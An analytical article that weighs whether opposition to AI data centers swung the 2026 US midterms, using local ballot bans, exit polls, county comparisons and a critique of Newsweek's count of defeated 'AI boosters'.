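Oregon is in Lucas County, which usually votes Democratic. It borders Wood County, where Brown filmed an ad attacking Husted over a very large data center under construction. Oregon's limit is low for an AI data center. The Stargate project in Saline Township, Michigan, would use 56 times as much power as Oregon allows. Even the 26-megawatt project that Allen Park, Michigan, rejected would have slightly exceeded the limit.

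A 25-megawatt limit still allows a data center that uses as much electricity as about 18,000 homes, based on Ben Green's comparison for the Saline site. A bank or hospital network might need a data center of that size or smaller. How well the rule works will depend partly on whether the limit covers a whole site. If it applied to each building separately, a developer could build several 24-megawatt data centers next to one another.

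Upper Sandusky is in Wyandot County, where Trump won well over two-thirds of the vote in 2024. City officials can no longer approve a data center of any size, even if the company offers to pay all its own costs.

The ban's main weakness is that it applies only within the city limits. A small city has few empty plots large enough for a data center, and a developer could look for farmland in a nearby township, where the city's voters have no say. The project might be built only a few miles away, with its taxes going to a different local government.

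Trapnell lists seven other Ohio communities that approved bans. Conneaut, Defiance and Sunbury adopted the same 25-megawatt limit as Oregon, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua and Urbana banned data centers outright.

These communities do not represent the country, because residents or officials had to put each question on the ballot and were most likely to do so where a project had already caused a dispute. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so only about one in a thousand voted on data centers that day. Elsewhere, councils and zoning boards will continue to decide on projects.

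## How much data centers affected the results

Democrats campaigned against data centers and won almost everywhere, and many commentators concluded that the campaign helped them win. Republicans probably lost some votes over data centers, but the effect would have had to be very large to decide control of Congress. To keep their Senate majority, Republicans needed to hold six of the nine seats they lost, and in the House they fell more than 40 seats short.

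Data centers could more easily have changed the result of a single race. Sherrod Brown won Ohio by about 250,000 votes. Each person who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so about 125,000 switchers, or 2.7% of those who voted, would have been enough to change the result. The equivalent share was 3.6% in Michigan and about 2.3% in South Carolina. If unhappy Republicans stayed home instead of switching, it would have taken twice as many.

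### The case that the issue moved votes

In an article for The Conversation, four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst suggest that the Democratic sweep and the local votes against data centers are related, and that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. Talking Points Memo reprinted the article under a headline that makes a stronger claim, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

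Their evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data center in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) adds that even the strongest MAGA supporters were opposed, by 42% to 25%, and that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March. These figures show that Republicans were on the unpopular side of the issue, but not why people voted as they did three months later.

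A Politico poll published less than two weeks before the election found that half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Supporting data center construction slightly helped a candidate in January, but by October it put off more people than it attracted. Questions like this tend to exaggerate an issue's effect on votes, because a committed Democrat can say that a candidate's opposition to data centers makes them "more likely" to vote Democratic even if they already planned to.

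Supporters of the argument also point to the winners. PBS News notes in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats with hard-line positions won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centers. Slade, Stockton and colleagues write in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (2026) that candidates who backed state or national moratoriums won at every level of government. Some moratorium supporters also lost, including Mike Rogers in Michigan. Democrats won nearly everything that year, so any position popular among their candidates would have a good record.

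Campaigns acted as if the issue would win votes. The Tech Oversight Project, a group run by former Democratic staffers, found that paid ads in 136 federal and governors' races included messages about holding technology companies accountable, according to Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026). Those races included 74% of the House seats that the Democrats' campaign committee was trying to gain. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers. NPR had counted just over $21 million on the Democratic side by the end of August, so if the two counts are comparable, most of the money was spent in the last two months.

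The results of that spending offer less support for the argument. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered but reports that operatives in both parties told the New York Post, just before the vote, that the message was performing poorly. It also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats could no longer stand out by attacking them. A simpler possible explanation is that the party ran these ads mainly in its hardest target seats, where its candidates would have done worse than other Democrats whatever the ads said.

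### What voters said about their reasons

In the NBC News exit poll, the CBS News exit poll and the AP Voter Poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed a data center in their community. The NBC and CBS figures, both 76%, may come from the same interviews, because American networks usually share their exit polling. CBS found opposition among 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

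The surveys disagree about how much the issue weighed. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, compares them, and Reason supplies the figure from NBC's October poll:

| Survey | What it measured | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a "crucial" or "major" factor | 56% |
| NBC exit poll | They were "crucial" | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
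| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Positions influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| NBC, October | Data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% |

The polling company TrueDot ran an experiment that explains much of the spread. In late October, it surveyed 1,952 registered voters, divided at random into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked a follow-up question only if they said yes. The share reporting an influence was 24 points lower in the second group.

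OpenAI, which needs more data centers, paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low number. But NBC's October poll also found 3%, and the comparison between the survey's two halves would be sound whoever paid for it. People are more likely to report some influence when a question assumes there was some. The NBC exit poll's 56% may be too high for the same reason, since respondents rated the importance of a subject the poll had just named.

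The 33% figure doesn't measure how many people changed their vote, because a lifelong Democrat who hates data centers can truthfully say that the issue influenced them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats, but Republicans, most of whom opposed a data center in their area, still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

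The 3% who put data centers first could still have mattered in a close race. If a third of them had switched from Republican to Democrat because of the issue, the margin would have moved by 2 points. No survey shows how many did, and many of them were probably Democrats already. People who ranked the issue lower could have switched too.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Hart Research found battleground voters favoring Democrats by 21 points on AI data centers, a result publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power on 25 November. Democrats had led by only 7 points on AI in the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, but the two polls covered different people and topics. People who have just voted for a party may also rate it more highly on every subject.

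### Counties with and without data centers

Comparing places is useful because asking voters for their reasons has limits. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI safety, examined election returns from 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports the results.

Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state. The pattern held in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor and Senate, so it is unlikely to be the result of one unusual contest. Among counties that Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024, the gap was 2.1 points.

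These gaps are unadjusted averages, and developers don't choose counties at random. They look for land, power lines and fast internet connections, often near growing suburbs, where voters may have been moving toward Democrats anyway. Humans First therefore also compared strongly Republican counties that had only proposed projects with similar counties that had none. After adjusting for past votes, recent trends, population, race and whether the county was rural, it still found a gap of 1.1 points.

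The 1.1-point figure is the most useful one in the memo because a proposed data center can't yet have brought in new workers or changed the local economy, so any effect on the vote would have to come from the dispute over it. But the counties where residents organize against a project may differ from others in ways the group did not measure, and the group warns that its findings are an association and don't prove that data centers caused the shift.

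According to the memo, the Republican vote in strongly Republican counties with large data centers fell by 1.1% more than in comparable counties, while the Democratic vote did not differ significantly. This looks more like Republicans staying home than switching sides. The effect is small: in a county that votes 60% to 40% for Republicans, a 1.1% drop in Republican votes would narrow the margin by about half a point, much less than the unadjusted gap of 2.1 points.

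Even if the larger estimate were right and applied to every county in a state, including those with no data center, subtracting 2.2 points from the Democratic margins would leave Brown ahead by about 3 points in Ohio and Annie Andrews ahead by more than 2 in South Carolina.

The county method could also understate the effect, because it measures only how places near a data center differed from others. Brown's television ads ran across Ohio, and most opponents in the Milltown poll knew of no data center near their home. If Republicans lost 2 points over the issue in every county, a comparison between counties would show no effect.

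### Newsweek's count of defeated "AI boosters"

On 4 November, the day after the election, Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were "AI boosters". It concluded that lawmakers with the records most favorable to AI were the most likely to have lost.

The label comes from Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, which rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says the scorecard covers 537 members and draws on their votes, sponsored bills and public statements. The scorecard has separate scores for safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security and data centers.

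Newsweek's article does not give the score at which a member becomes a booster, or make clear whether the 13 got the label for their views on data centers or on AI in general. A member could favor AI in most respects and still want strict rules for data centers. Democrats, for example, average 3.9 on national security, where the two parties largely agree about competing with China, but only 1.97 on data centers. The 13 include Gabe Evans and Rob Bresnahan, who had both tried to respond to voters' complaints about data centers.

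Newsweek's article says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. It may have counted Darline Graham as a third, though it describes her as a recipient of AI money and doesn't give her a booster score. The two boosters it names are Jon Husted and Ashley Hinson of Iowa. Hinson was a House member running for an open Senate seat, so Husted is the only sitting senator it names as a booster, or one in five.

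The House percentage is correct, but the count of 15 defeated Republicans was made early and is almost certainly too low. Democrats ended with at least 45 more seats than they won in 2024, though some of those seats had no incumbent running.

The 87% describes only the Republicans who lost, which is a larger problem that a complete list would not fix. To know whether boosters were more likely to lose, Newsweek would also need the share of boosters among Republicans who survived in similar seats. The table shows three invented cases in which 60 Republicans defend equally competitive seats and 15 lose, 13 of them boosters. The cases differ only in how many of the 45 survivors are boosters.

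| Hypothetical case | Boosters among the 45 survivors | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosters did worse | 27 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| No difference | 39 (87%) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Boosters did better | 43 (96%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Newsweek's 87% is consistent with all three cases. The second is quite plausible, because Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centers, which the scorecard calls "Lean Booster". If most Republicans were boosters, most defeated Republicans would be too. The defeated Republicans also have to be compared with survivors from similar seats, since a booster's win in a district that Trump carried by 40 points shows very little about the effect of data centers.

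Some of the 13 had other problems. Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey was absent from Congress for a long period without explanation, then revealed that he was being treated for depression (Hayes and Yi, 2026, *Rebecca Bennett flips NJ Republican House seat for Democrats*). Democrats were already targeting his district.

### New Jersey's 2nd district

In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, published in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic, Aronoff (2026) used another New Jersey district as her main example. She argued that a surprise Democratic win in the 2nd district, in the south of the state, pointed to the role data centers had played nationally.

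Jeff Van Drew, who was elected as a Democrat and became a Republican in 2019, won his New Jersey district by 17 points in 2024. When Hayes and Yi (2026) reported his concession in *Republican Jeff Van Drew concedes NJ congressional seat in surprise victory*, Zack Mullock, the mayor of Cape May, was leading him by nearly 5 points with 70% of the vote counted, a swing of about 22 points.

Much of the swing was national. Republicans won the national House vote by nearly 3 points in 2024 and lost it by 14 in 2026, a swing of about 17 points. That leaves roughly 5 points of the district's swing for local factors, including the candidates. The swing can also be measured from Trump's 2024 margin in the district, which was more than 12 points, according to Brodner (2026), in *U.S. Rep. Jeff Van Drew concedes to Democrat Zack Mullock*. By that measure, the district swung about 17 points, the same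 as the country, leaving no extra swing for local factors to explain.

Van Drew's loss may have had other causes too. He had promised Trump his "undying support". The Inquirer's *Gov. Mikie Sherrill said she’s calling in support for Zack Mullock* reports that New Jersey's Democratic governor told a rally that Mullock would never take a loyalty oath to a president, and stressed his family's local roots. National Democrats had largely ignored the race, but began spending on it in the last few weeks. Offshore wind farms probably made little difference, since both candidates opposed them, according to Heatmap News' *A Chief Antagonist of Offshore Wind Loses His Seat* (2026).

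Van Drew's defeat also doesn't clearly support Newsweek's theory. He conceded the night before its article appeared, but he is not among the 13 boosters it names. Either he was one of the two defeated Republicans who were not boosters, or Newsweek had not yet counted him. Data centers may have won Mullock some votes, but the district moved about as far as the rest of the country, so the result is weak evidence that they decided the race.

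### Other explanations for the Republican losses

A Republican defeat could be explained without data centers. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, Trump's approval was at a record low in October, and prices were high. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, adds the war in Iran and its effect on gasoline prices. He accepts that these conditions pointed to a Democratic victory but says few people predicted one so large.

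Voters ranked several of these subjects far above data centers. According to Lundry, these are the shares that called each one a crucial or major factor in the NBC exit poll:

| Subject | Crucial or major factor |
| --- | --- |
| Government corruption | 90% |
| The cost of living | 89% |
| The war in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

In an October column, *Trump?*, Heffernan (2026) ranked data centers above the president, diesel prices, immigration enforcement and corruption as a cause of public anger. In the exit poll, at least two of those ranked above data centers. Among TrueDot's respondents, 38% wanted Washington to concentrate on the economy in 2027, 27% on grocery costs and 10% on data centers.

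The timing also supports the older explanations. Kyle Kondik called Ohio a toss-up in June, before Brown had run any ads about data centers, and attributed the change to the national environment.

Democrats led by 8 points among likely voters in October and won the House vote by 14. Data centers could explain part of the difference, but it isn't evidence that they affected the result, because anything else that changed late or that pollsters missed could also explain it, including Republicans who decided not to vote.

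Data centers are also hard to separate from the two subjects at the top of the table. Higher electricity bills were the most common concern about data centers in the TrueDot survey, at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the grid, at 15% each. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", and that data centers combined the two because their builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power.

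Lundry similarly describes an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see and vote against, since they could not vote on grocery prices. This explains the lopsided local results well, but it explains less about a Senate race, where voters angry about prices could choose the Democrat regardless of data centers. Some of the anger may have been about political power rather than money. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said a feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who mentioned the data centers themselves.

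Jael Holzman, who covers local opposition to energy projects for Heatmap News, argues that data centers clearly had a role in the election, since they were a favorite target in Democratic ads, but that the evidence suggests they "probably didn’t actually flip many votes". Heatmap had little reason to play the issue down, because its own polls had found some of the strongest opposition to data centers anywhere.

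### Whether breaking with the White House helped Republicans

The best-known Republicans who turned against data centers all lost: Rogers in Michigan, Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton in Texas, Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio and Stacy Garrity in Pennsylvania. If data centers were losing Republicans votes, candidates who turned against data centers should have done better than Republicans who did not.

Their margins also don't show whether breaking with the White House helped or hurt. Rogers in Michigan and Paxton in Texas both broke with it, but of the four Senate candidates in the previous section's table, Rogers had the smallest swing against him from Trump's 2024 result and Paxton had the largest. Graham, whom Trump supported, came between them.

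Ohio comes closest to a fair test, because the same voters chose a governor and a senator on the same day. Ramaswamy, running for governor, had promised to halt data center approvals. Husted, running for the Senate, had made no such promise and had long promoted the industry. Both lost by about 5 points. If the issue had been decisive, Husted should have done noticeably worse. But the two men faced different opponents, and Ramaswamy had praised the boom a year earlier, so voters may not have believed his change of mind.

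Republicans at risk of losing had much more reason to break with the president than those who expected to win comfortably. The group that broke with him would therefore have done worse than the rest even if the decision gained each of them a point or two. Most of them also broke with him in August, after voters had heard for months that the party wanted data centers, and several called for things they would have had no power to deliver if elected.

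Measuring the effect of what Republican candidates said about data centers would require a full list of the candidates, a record of what each said and when, and a comparison between those who had similar chances before they spoke. The few well-known cases show only that a late change of position was not enough for a Republican to win in a bad year for the party.

### What the parties, the White House and the industry did next

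National Journal's *After midterms, Trump's message remains tone deaf* (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses largely to voters' opinion of Trump, but Van Drew told supporters on election night that he was "not going to blame Donald Trump".

The White House can keep most of its data center policy without the new Congress's support. Trump's permitting order didn't need a vote, and he could veto any law repealing it. The UMass researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda. That may be true even if data centers won them few votes, because politicians respond to what they think won the election.

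Some conservatives drew a similar lesson for Republicans. Humans First described its county results as a "data center penalty" and identified 114 large projects proposed in 92 strongly Republican counties, any of which could become another local fight. Humans First wants its party to take AI risks seriously, so it has an interest in showing that ignoring them loses votes. Its warning is also consistent with the NRSC's August memo to AI companies.

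The states are likely to act first. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, ran on halting new projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centers, according to a Cleanview estimate cited by Heatmap News. That is about 63 times the demand of the Stargate site in Michigan. Developers often announce more than they build, so she could delay less construction than the estimate suggests. She may also need help from the state's utility commissioners, whom Abbott appointed to fixed terms.

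James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, though that decision belongs to the state legislature, not a US senator. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the exemption is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

AI and data center stocks fell after the vote, before any of the winners took office, and Heatmap News connects the drop to Hinojosa's victory in particular. The drop suggests that investors expected the winners to keep their promises, and expected data centers to become slower or more expensive to build as a result. It does not show why Texans voted for Hinojosa.
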